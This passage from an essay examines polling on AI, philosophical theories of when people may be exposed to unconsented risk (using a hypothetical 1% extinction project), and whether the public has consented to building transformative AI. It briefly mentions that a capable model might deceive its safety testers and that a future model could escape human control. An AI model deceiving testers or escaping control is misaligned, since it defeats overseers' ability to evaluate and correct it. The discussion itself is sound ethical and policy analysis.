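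Opinions also seem fairly stable over a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. That is about as consistent as their reports of how often they used AI (0.66), though actual use can change in four months. Many people changed their minds, but in both directions, so the share expecting a negative impact fell only from 42% to 39%.

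Stable opinions can change quickly when an issue affects people directly. In the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. General opinion can shift too. Napolitan News Service (2026) found that in July 2025, registered voters who thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America outnumbered those who thought them bad by 20 points. By March 2026, the two groups were equal.

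In nearly all these polls, respondents weigh safety against distant drawbacks, such as slower innovation or China pulling ahead. Slingshot's respondents were sceptical of AI in war when asked about it in the abstract, but when the question described the military using AI to find targets in Iran, the largest group supported it. Support for slowing AI development might also shrink if pollsters described a particular loss, such as a cancer treatment arriving five years later.

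## When may people be exposed to a risk they have not agreed to?

Most moral theories allow people to impose small risks on others without asking, as drivers do every day. The theories differ on much larger risks, such as a 1% chance of killing everyone. Some would permit it if the benefits were big enough, while others would forbid it regardless.

If every risk needed the consent of everyone who bore it, any pedestrian could ban cars from her town by refusing, and her neighbours could stop her burning coal at home because the smoke slightly raises their risk of illness. Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* takes up this difficulty. But if nobody ever needed consent, a man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger as long as his revolver had enough chambers. With one bullet in a million chambers, the stranger would be about as likely to die as the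 average Briton is to die on the roads in a fortnight, but most people would still think the man had wronged him.

So the size of the risk can't be the only difference between driving and roulette. The importance of the purpose doesn't fully explain the difference either, since people also drive across town for ice cream. As Burri (2022) notes in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, we often risk serious harm to innocent people for trivial benefits. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the view that some risks are permissible only with the other person's consent and others are permissible without it. It is hard to find a principle that separates the two. Chauncey Starr's finding about voluntary and involuntary risks doesn't provide one, because it concerns the risks people tolerate, which may differ from the risks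 others are permitted to impose on them.

### A 1% chance of killing everyone

To compare the theories, suppose a company can launch a project with a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive and a 99% chance of greatly benefiting each of them. The 1% is invented, and is lower than the odds Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano have given for AI.

The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, about the population of Germany. "Expected" is a technical word here, because the project kills either nobody or everyone.

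Regulators of industrial hazards work with much smaller numbers. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set out its risk limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| What the limit covers | Chance of death | How many times larger 1% is |
|---|---|---|
| The most a worker should face | 1 in 1,000 a year | 10 |
| The most a member of the public should face for the wider good of society | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 |
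| The level below which a risk needs little further attention | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 10,000 |

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find.

The comparison is a little unfair to the project, because the British limits are annual and the project happens once. Someone who lived for 80 years at the maximum tolerable risk for the public would run a lifetime risk of about 0.8%. The project would expose each person to slightly more than that all at once.

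In another respect the comparison is too lenient, since an individual limit ignores whether people die separately or together. Under a separate rule, the British regulator considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, though the regulator never intended the rule for accidents of that size. Hansson also points out that such limits show which risks people accept, and that this doesn't make those risks acceptable.

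### Adding up the harms and benefits

Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, the standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total.

The 1% project does well on this test if only people alive today count. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, the figure in Nick Bostrom's simplest model. A 1% chance of losing those years shortens each person's expected remaining life by 0.4 years, and a 99% chance of gaining five months would make up for it. A cure for most cancers would probably add more than five months.

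The verdict changes if people who might be born later also count. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. A 1% chance of preventing all those lives amounts to 100 trillion expected lives lost, which a few extra months for people alive today can't outweigh. The project could still pass if it made some later extinction less likely. So the answer depends mostly on who counts, which can't be determined by calculating expected lives.

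When a decision affects a large number of separate accidents, there is a good practical reason to multiply harms by their probabilities. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance largely evens out over so many accidents, so compulsory belts really will save about 100 lives a year.

The argument fails for one-off choices. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but someone choosing between them can't know which will kill fewer people. A government can avoid this problem by applying one rule to a large group of decisions, so that good luck in some cases balances bad luck in others. Hansson thinks this has an absolute limit, because some events, such as a nuclear war, are too big for any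 number of other decisions to balance.

Hansson also objects that the method ignores who bears the risk. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so the method favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

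This objection has less force against the 1% project, which puts everyone in equal danger. But there is still the problem that a consequentialist calculation, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes, makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for some advantage and making someone else take it for the same purpose. A climber who accepts a 1% chance of death is brave or foolish, but it is worse for him to impose that risk on a stranger by tying them to his rope.

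### Actual, tacit and hypothetical agreement

MacLean (2012) notes in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that consent distinguishes employment from servitude. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) argues that when a central authority imposes a risk, the most promising justification is the consent of the people affected. But nobody can get actual consent from very large numbers of people.

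To go ahead with the 1% project, the company would need all 8 billion people to agree, including infants, prisoners and people nobody can reach. A single refusal would stop it. MacLean therefore turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models, each of which can justify more than the last but is more controversial. This pattern makes sense because a model that relies less on what people actually said can cover more decisions but looks less like agreement.

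Tacit consent is agreement inferred from a person's conduct. In the 17th century John Locke argued that anyone who uses a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave does not consent by staying. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, and who does not agree to obey the captain by staying aboard instead of jumping into the sea. Hume's reply is even stronger against the 1% project, because people have no way to move off the Earth, whereas a peasant might one day save enough to emigrate.

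Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would give under stated conditions. The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome was least bad, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the best average prospects.

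Under Harsanyi's rule, people would accept the 1% project for a few extra months of life each. Under Rawls's rule, they would apparently refuse it, provided that everyone's sudden death is worse than the worst life in the world as it is. (Rawls meant his rule for choosing society's basic institutions, so he might have objected to this use of it.) Hansson concludes from the debate between such views that people in such a position would not all adopt the same rule for risky choices. A company that relied on hypothetical consent could therefore choose whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

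The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection, that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. Even if someone would have sold her house for a fair price, a buyer who never asked has no right to move in. Hypothetical consent carries more weight when the person can't be asked, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. It is harder to see why it should count when people can be asked and could refuse.

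### Nozick on fear and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick began with individual rights, which he pictured as a boundary around each person. He asked why people should not be allowed to cross one another's boundaries if they fully compensate the victims afterwards.

Nozick's main answer was fear. If people could assault anyone as long as they paid compensation, everyone would be anxious, including the many people who were never attacked and so never compensated. He argued that the public therefore has a legitimate interest in prohibiting acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated. Someone who might lose the use of his car for a while, with full compensation, doesn't spend the month in dread, but someone who might have his arm broken does, even if he would receive $500 more than full compensation.

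Nozick thought this was possible because fear "focuses upon parts of packages" and not on their overall balance, which would also help explain mixed feelings about AI.

On Nozick's argument, public fear matters morally as well as politically. If most people dread the 1% project, that is a reason to prohibit it, even before anyone works out whether it is worthwhile. But fear isn't sufficient, because the question of prohibition arises only for acts that cross, or might cross, someone's boundary, and showing a frightening film does not. Nozick also admitted that people might learn to tolerate such acts if they grew up among them, in which case their fear wouldn't be a very deep reason for prohibition.

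He had other reasons for not allowing people simply to pay for the harm they do. Some injuries may be beyond compensation, and a person who risks a large harm may not be able to afford to compensate the victims. Both reasons apply to the 1% project, because no company could pay for 8 billion deaths and nobody would be alive to receive the money.

Nozick found risk harder to deal with than certain harm. He asked how improbable a rights violation must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates rights. One possibility is a lower cutoff for more severe harms, so that an act violates a person's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds some fixed value. He didn't think this worked for the natural-rights tradition. As Hansson explains, that tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no minimum harm that could serve as the fixed value.

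Acts that are each too safe to worry anyone can also be dangerous when added together. Nozick thought it would be unnecessarily strict to ban them all, so someone has to choose which to allow. He suggested that a society might decide to allow trains and mining because they are valuable enough, and to forbid compulsory Russian roulette at the same odds because it isn't. That matches most people's judgment about driving and roulette, but it requires a body with the right to decide what is valuable enough. Nozick saw that people living without a government would have no such body. Today's governments are in much the same position when a risk affects the whole world.

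According to Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Nozick also thought that anyone disadvantaged by a ban on an act that only might do harm should be compensated. One exception is someone who threatens to play Russian roulette on a stranger only so that the stranger will pay him to stop.

An AI company that wants to cure diseases is different from that blackmailer, because it has a reason for its project besides being paid to abandon it. So if the public banned the project, Nozick's principle might require the public to compensate the company. The amount is unclear, since Nozick admitted that he had no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. Handfield adds that even someone who sincerely wants to play Russian roulette is supposed to suffer no disadvantage from being forbidden to play. A ban would also hurt patients who were waiting for a cure, but they seem to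 be owed nothing under the principle, because nobody has forbidden them to do anything.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and asks when that right can be overridden. He builds his answer in steps, proposing a rule, finding a case it gets wrong, and revising the rule.

| When a person may be put at risk | What is wrong with the rule |
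|---|---|
| Someone gains more than she stands to lose | It lets others exploit her for their own gain |
| She herself gains more than she stands to lose | It would stop almost all traffic, since strangers' driving is no use to her |
| As above, or she and others all run the same risk under a system that benefits her | It covers drivers who endanger one another, but not exchanges of different risks |
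| The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits her | It allows one class to do the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
| The risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her | This is Hansson's own proposal |

An example shows why the fourth rule is better than the third. A factory's fumes slightly endanger its neighbours, who don't use its product. A distant factory makes something those neighbours do use, and its fumes endanger people who buy the first factory's product. The two groups are exchanging different risks, and both can be better off.

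This is a convincing account of driving. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians can also drive, take the bus or order a parcel, and they gain from living in a society with roads. The account also explains the roulette case, because no system of compulsory roulette would leave the sleeping stranger better off.

The 1% project doesn't fit this reasoning so easily. Drivers have equal rights to endanger one another, but nobody thinks everyone should have an equal right to run a project that might end humanity. If 69 companies each ran one, and the risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be just under half. A farmer in Peru can't be compensated for his share of the danger with permission to impose a similar danger on the company, so his compensation would have to come entirely from the project's benefits.

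The project could still satisfy Hansson's rule if the benefits were large and fairly divided. "Great benefit to everyone" doesn't guarantee a fair division. If the company's owners received most of the wealth and the farmer received a slightly better harvest, the two would have run the same risk of death for very different rewards. In later work Hansson added that people should have as much influence over the risk as everyone in their position can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. A project that a company's board approved on its own would clearly fail that condition.

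Hansson's proposal leaves open who decides whether the system benefits a particular person. Suppose a healthy 20-year-old thinks the bet is bad for her, and the company's economists think it is good for her. If her opinion settles the matter, she has a veto, and the problem of paralysis returns. If the economists' opinion settles it, the project relies on the agreement they think she ought to give. The influence condition offers a way to settle such questions, since she could have a vote without a veto.

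### Judging before or after the outcome

Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His version compares individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so many mild headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

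When an action is risky, contractualists have to decide whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) gives an example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

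The second vaccine would kill nobody, but about 1,000 children would die because it failed to protect them. Their objection is stronger than anyone's objection to a limp, so a contractualist who judges by outcomes would choose the first vaccine. A contractualist who judges beforehand would compare each child's prospects under the two vaccines. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is better than a certain limp, the second vaccine gives every child better prospects, and no parent would have a good reason to object. Frick favours judging beforehand, while Scanlon originally judged by outcomes.

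Both methods have awkward results. Judging by the outcome seems to make almost any large building project wrong, because someone will probably die in an accident and death is a stronger objection than inconvenience. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends this method as a viable option but concedes that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging beforehand has consequences contractualists should find very hard to accept. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* makes the related complaint that if a risk was in everyone's interest beforehand, it is unclear why its victims should receive any compensation afterwards. Endörfer thinks requiring compensation for harm is likely to be an important part of any compromise between banning useful activities and simply allowing them.

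The 1% project could be permissible if it is judged by each person's prospects beforehand. Each person would compare a 99% chance of a great benefit with a 1% chance of death. If the benefit were centuries of life, as in Bostrom's mortality argument, even a healthy child's prospects might improve, and nobody would then have a self-interested reason to reject the project.

If a risky project is judged by its outcomes, whether it is permissible depends on the benefit. If the project would only make people richer, those who might die have a much stronger objection than those who would miss out on the wealth, and the project is wrong. If it would save people from fatal diseases, those who would die without it have an equally strong objection to cancelling it. Contractualists who refuse to consider how many people are on each side then have no obvious way to decide between them.

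Neither method captures what seems worst about extinction. Because contractualists consider objections one at a time, a person has almost the same objection to a 1% risk of dying alone as to a 1% risk of dying along with everyone else. Yet a woman who would accept a 1% risk of dying in an operation might well refuse the same risk if her children and everybody else's would die with her. Contractualists can count her grief and the loss of what she hoped to leave behind, but nobody in particular suffers the end of humanity. Frick doesn't claim that contractualism is the whole of morality, so he could accept other reasons against the project.

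Frick also requires each step of a project to be justifiable when someone takes it, even if the whole plan was in everyone's interest at the start. Suppose doctors plan a medical experiment that will save many children but kill one, chosen by lot. Every child might have better prospects with the experiment than without it. Once the doctors have drawn a name, however, they can't justify killing that child by pointing to the odds she had the day before. Similarly, a company that began the project at a 1% risk and learned halfway through that the risk was 10% would need a new justification.

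### Why extinction is different

Compensation, insurance and learning from accidents make ordinary risks easier to justify. If a dam collapses, the power company can pay the victims, an insurer can spread the cost across many other dams, and engineers can build safer ones. None of this would be possible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate, share the cost or learn from the accident.

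That is a serious problem for any theory that relies on compensating people. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a rule that it is wrong to risk a harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. The 1% project would clearly break this rule. But the rule would also forbid driving unless it made some allowance for very small probabilities and for ordinary deaths, which are also irreparable.

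Future people raise a different difficulty because nobody can ask for their consent. Parents and governments make decisions for them anyway, and can usually assume that they would prefer clean rivers to poisoned ones. But if humanity went extinct, those people would never exist. Some philosophers think that nobody can wrong a person who never exists, so the absence of future generations gives no one a complaint. Others think that preventing billions of good lives is a terrible loss even if it wrongs nobody. On either view, even a unanimous vote by everyone alive would not amount to the consent of future people.

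Häggström now regards arguments about the distant future as an "impractical detour" when the subject is AI. If AI may kill everyone alive, he thinks, there is no need to argue about people a million years from now. This is probably wise politically. But the deaths of people alive today can't settle the matter by themselves, because those people would also receive the benefits.

### Jonas's rule against staking humanity

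The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole to improve things. He accepted that almost every action gambles with other people's interests to some extent, and he thought people could risk part of those interests. He considered it debatable whether an individual has a right to commit suicide, but had no doubt that humanity doesn't. He also thought that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad ones.

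Jonas's rule forbids the 1% project, however wonderful the benefits. Consent makes no difference, because even if all 8 billion people agreed, they would be staking humanity's existence, which isn't theirs alone. The mortality argument makes no difference either, because humanity can go on after everyone now alive has died.

One objection to a flat ban is that it would sometimes make extinction more likely. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. Engineers can certainly deflect it, but the mission has a 1% chance of causing an equally deadly disaster. A flat ban would forbid the mission. It is hard to believe that concern for humanity's survival could require people to choose a 10% chance of extinction over a 1% chance.

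Jonas partly anticipated this. He allowed that a statesman may stake his nation's whole future to save it from destruction, though not to make it greater. If the same exception applied to humanity, people could risk extinction only to reduce the risk of extinction. That rule covers the asteroid case and still forbids risking extinction for wealth or longer lives.

Advocates of AI can also appeal to the exception. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that so many other things threaten to wipe out humanity that the hope of AI saving us justifies some risk. This kind of argument could satisfy the amended rule, but it needs numbers. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that AI would halve it. AI would then remove 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, and it would take about 20 years to make up for a 1% risk at launch.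 Waiting a year would forgo one year of that reduction, so it would be better to wait whenever another year of safety work cut the launch risk by more than 0.05 points.

A company might make another version of the argument by saying that a careless competitor would launch with a 2% risk, so its own launch at 1% makes everyone safer. That is true only if its launch prevents the competitor's, because if both launch, the company has added to the danger.

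### Häggström on risking everything

Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who refused Bostrom's bet, applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he imagined sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

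He then compared the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström saw three differences. The risk in the taxi is known, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI. The stakes are far higher with AI. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman had asked almost none of the 8 billion people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks all three give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

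The second difference is less clear than the others, because the possible benefits of AI are also vastly greater than saving five minutes. If the taxi were taking a passenger with a heart attack to hospital, jumping the bridge at a 1% risk might be sensible. The third difference would remain, because the passengers would still expect the driver to ask.

Humanity's survival after GPT-5 came out that month doesn't show that the release was acceptable. Hansson imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50% risk that the bridge will collapse. If it holds, few people would say that her decision was right, because she was only lucky.

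Häggström's section on tolerable risk uses Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept in order to keep developing it. Aaronson set his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his is far above 1 in 10³⁰, which is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street, and far below the current risk from AI, which he puts at 10% or more.

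A risk of one in a million would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He still hesitates to rule out such a risk on expected deaths alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions. That hesitation hardly applies to the 1% project, because 1% isn't a tiny probability, and people insure their houses against much less likely events.

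He also warns against applying the limit to each product separately. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. After a few dozen releases (35, if each carried an independent 2% risk), extinction would be more likely than not. The risks are not independent, because surviving one model is some evidence that a similar one is safe. Even so, a limit on the total risk would protect people better than a limit per release.

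Since nobody knows the real probability, it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He doesn't think their safety tests can do this, partly because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and partly because a capable model might deceive its testers. An example from Hansson supports putting the burden on developers. A man checks a revolver carefully and concludes that it is empty. Someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse, even though he has learned nothing new about the gun, because the consequences of being wrong are now worse.

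Häggström argues that companies need collective consent through democratic procedures, rather than individual consent from all 8 billion people. Drawing on another article by Hansson, he argues that the informed consent doctors obtain from patients doesn't transfer well to large engineering projects. If everyone has a veto, nothing that affects many people can go ahead, and if they don't, some of them will bear the risk without having agreed to it. For AI, collective consent would mean elections in which its risks were at the centre of the campaign and voters were well informed about them. In August 2025, he saw no sign of either.

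## Has the public agreed to the building of transformative AI?

The public has not agreed to the building of superintelligence, and there is little evidence that it has agreed to transformative AI more generally. More than a billion people use AI, investors fund it and elected governments allow it. These are forms of acceptance, but they do not show that the people who would bear the risk of catastrophe have accepted that risk. Government permission comes closest to public consent, because governments have the authority to decide on their citizens' behalf.

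### The complaint that nobody asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Early supporters ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

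Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and would only require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second would also let the public refuse a system that scientists considered safe. The statement doesn't define strong buy-in, so it leaves open whose support would count and how large a majority would be enough. Its clearest effect would be to change the default. At present developers may go ahead without the public's agreement unless a government stops them, but under the statement they would have to wait until the public agreed.

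Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and that the institute had asked and people found it unacceptable. The institute had polled 2,000 American adults. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including anyone who was unsure. The poll is good evidence that Americans have not agreed, but it did not cover people in other countries.

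In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, argue without relying on polls that building AGI is a choice, and that "a few people at very few companies" are making it for everyone. They think public debate has focused too much on guardrails, which assume that someone will build AGI, and has skipped the question of whether to build it. They want a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds it. They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, since a company that invites the public to comment on how its chatbot should behave still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

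Lazar's work on political power suggests why a good purpose isn't enough to justify a company's decision to build transformative AI. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), which is about the power of online platforms and other software that connects people, he argues that those who govern others need justified ends, legitimate procedures and the authority to use them. Suppose an AI company's board votes, after careful discussion, to build a system that could cure cancer and might kill everyone. The end may be justified and the board may have followed its own rules, but nobody outside the company authorized it to decide for them.

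Sam Altman raised the same problem in 2016, when he said that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for then releasing their chatbots without asking anyone.

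The journalist Derek Thompson pointed out to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic itself has compared AI to them. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. He later told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", and that people need to keep control through government policy (Islam and Hays, in *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*).

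Clark's comparison to a factory that makes both scooters and warheads shows why governments can't simply treat AI as a weapon. It also shows why it is hard to infer consent from what people buy, since people in a town may welcome the factory's scooters without agreeing to its warheads.

### What using a chatbot agrees to

ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its launch, faster than any earlier consumer application. Its popularity shows that people find it useful, and may show that they accept the ordinary risks of using it, such as a wrong answer. One could argue that they have accepted more than this, because OpenAI's public charter describes its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and paying subscribers help to fund that goal and could have found out about it.

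But most users probably haven't read the charter, and people can't agree to a risk they don't know about. Some also use AI under pressure. Suppose ten translators would all prefer that nobody used AI. Once one of them uses it to work twice as fast, the others must follow or lose their clients, and soon all ten use it. Their use shows only what each prefers when the others already have AI, not what they would have chosen together. Americans' use of AI has grown alongside their pessimism about it, as one would expect if many of them are in the translators' position.

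Even a well-informed and enthusiastic user agrees only to the product. Someone who relies on a chatbot to plan meals can oppose a system that outthinks all of humanity without contradicting themselves. And if every user did agree to superintelligence, they still couldn't agree on behalf of the about seven billion people who don't use AI.

Consent also normally includes the power to change one's mind. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on citizens' ability to revoke their consent, so the public needs a way to raise problems with AI systems after their release. A dissatisfied customer can stop using a chatbot, but she would still be in danger if the company's next model escaped human control.

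### What elected governments can authorise

Elected governments have a much better claim to speak for the public. They go to war, license reactors and set speed limits without every citizen's agreement, and most people accept their right to do so. If the US Congress openly debated superintelligence and passed a law allowing it under strict conditions, Americans who had opposed the law would have lost a fair contest. Forethought's essay *AGI and World Government* argues that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. It warns that AGI built by a private company would by default serve the chief executive or whoever controls the company, and that the largest shareholders are probably a small fraction of society.

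Governments currently allow advanced AI mostly by not forbidding it. This inaction is a decision of a kind only where legislators have considered the question. Even when they have discussed AI for years and left it largely alone, that is weak evidence of public support, because a small group can often block a bill that most people want. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of Americans thought their government had done too little to regulate AI. Government funding for AI research is similarly ambiguous, since paying for university computers or medical software doesn't authorise superintelligence, just as funding biology doesn't authorise human cloning.

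Dario Amodei gives a reason for the slow start that doesn't depend on the companies' self-interest. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or become a threat itself, but not exactly how. It feared that early laws would burden companies without preventing these dangers, so it favoured requiring developers to disclose information. He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

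The dilemma also applies to consent. If a government asks voters early, they don't know what they are agreeing to, but if it waits, they may be unable to refuse. So postponing detailed rules for a while is reasonable, but the delay doesn't count as public approval.

Lazar and Pascal see a further problem even with safe superintelligence. If AI governed better than people did, they expect people would be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and finally choose society's priorities. Voters usually accept a bad government because they can remove it at the next election. A vote to build superintelligence might permanently weaken that ability, so a narrow majority at one election seems a poor basis for the decision. Many constitutions already require more than a simple majority for amendments.

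### What investors and customers show

The success of AI companies shows that customers value their products and that investors expect profits. Markets reveal such things well, but they weight people's preferences by their wealth. A hedge fund therefore has more influence over the direction of AI than a village in Malawi, although the villagers have as much to lose. Lazar and Pascal argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that investment will determine its agenda, whatever its corporate structure.

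Market prices also leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling. When customers buy from a polluting factory, they don't consent to the pollution on behalf of its neighbours. Governments can often correct the price by making the factory pay for the damage, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

Even investors' own fear of extinction may not affect the price of AI shares. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Selling her AI shares to buy farmland wouldn't protect her, because the farmland would be useless to her if she were dead. AI share prices can therefore be high even if many of the people buying the shares are afraid.

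### Vetoes, delay and rivals

One objection to requiring consent is that it favours people who like things as they are. Nobody held a vote on the printing press or electricity, and a vote might have gone against them. People in poverty never agreed to the present state of the world, so it seems unfair that they should need permission to change it while comfortable people need only say no. This is a good argument against giving every individual a veto, but it is weaker against requiring a majority, and weaker still for a technology whose own makers think it could kill everyone. Earlier inventions did great harm, but nobody had good reason to think that electricity would end humanity.

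Masley makes a more political version of the objection in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* He distinguishes a pluralist democracy, in which people with very different ideas of a good life share power, from a homogenizing one, in which people force a single vision on each other. He finds it ominous when people call AI undemocratic because the public dislikes it. He argues that most people's disapproval of AI poems is no reason to stop a lonely man from enjoying them.

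Masley is right about uses that mostly affect the user. His principle gives much less support to building superintelligence, because a company that risked everyone's life for its own idea of a better future would be forcing that idea on people who reject it.

The most serious objection is that people will die because of a delay. Bostrom, in a paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by pointing out that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. People who die in the meantime haven't consented to the delay either.

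About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence prevented all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a rough calculation that counts each death equally suggests that a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough. Bostrom's simplest model assumes a death rate about three times as high, which favours shorter delays.

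If only people alive today count, the harm from delay could outweigh a small gain in safety, but probably not a large one. Some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence think delay would do less harm than Bostrom assumes. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants companies to quickly develop AI tools for curing diseases and thinks superintelligence is unnecessary. Nobody knows whether such tools could do everything a superintelligence could.

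The lives lost to delay are a strong reason to ask the public soon, and a reason for people to say yes, but they don't entitle a company to go ahead without asking. A doctor who discovered a life-saving drug with a small risk of killing everyone in town would be wrong to secretly put it in the water supply. She could campaign for it, and the town council could decide. American towns have added fluoride to their water in roughly this way, through a public decision but without every resident's agreement.

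People also object that one country's voters can't bind its rivals. If Americans refused superintelligence and a Chinese company built it anyway, Americans would face the danger with no control over it. This gives voters a reason to hesitate before stopping their own companies. But a competitor's willingness to endanger people doesn't mean they have agreed to it, and companies in both countries can use the same excuse.

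The rivalry makes an international agreement more important. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. It acknowledges that the world would give up useful AI and that enforcement could create openings for authoritarian rule, though it argues that the present course carries a greater risk of such rule. Preventing the imposition of superintelligence might therefore require imposing intrusive inspections of computers, and people living under those inspections would have as much right to ask who authorised them as others have to ask who authorised superintelligence.

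### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five reasons why he thinks calls for the public to take part in more decisions about AI are misguided.

| Objection to broader participation | An example of the problem |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't create the kind of power that needs this justification | Nobody thinks a bakery needs a vote before it changes its recipes |
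| It duplicates existing institutions | Legislators, courts and regulators already answer to the public |
| It uses a lot of resources, which creates injustices | Retired people can attend evening meetings more easily than shift workers |
| It is morally short-sighted | A majority may overlook harm to a small group |
| It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it | A biased hiring program needs fixing, and a meeting may not fix it |

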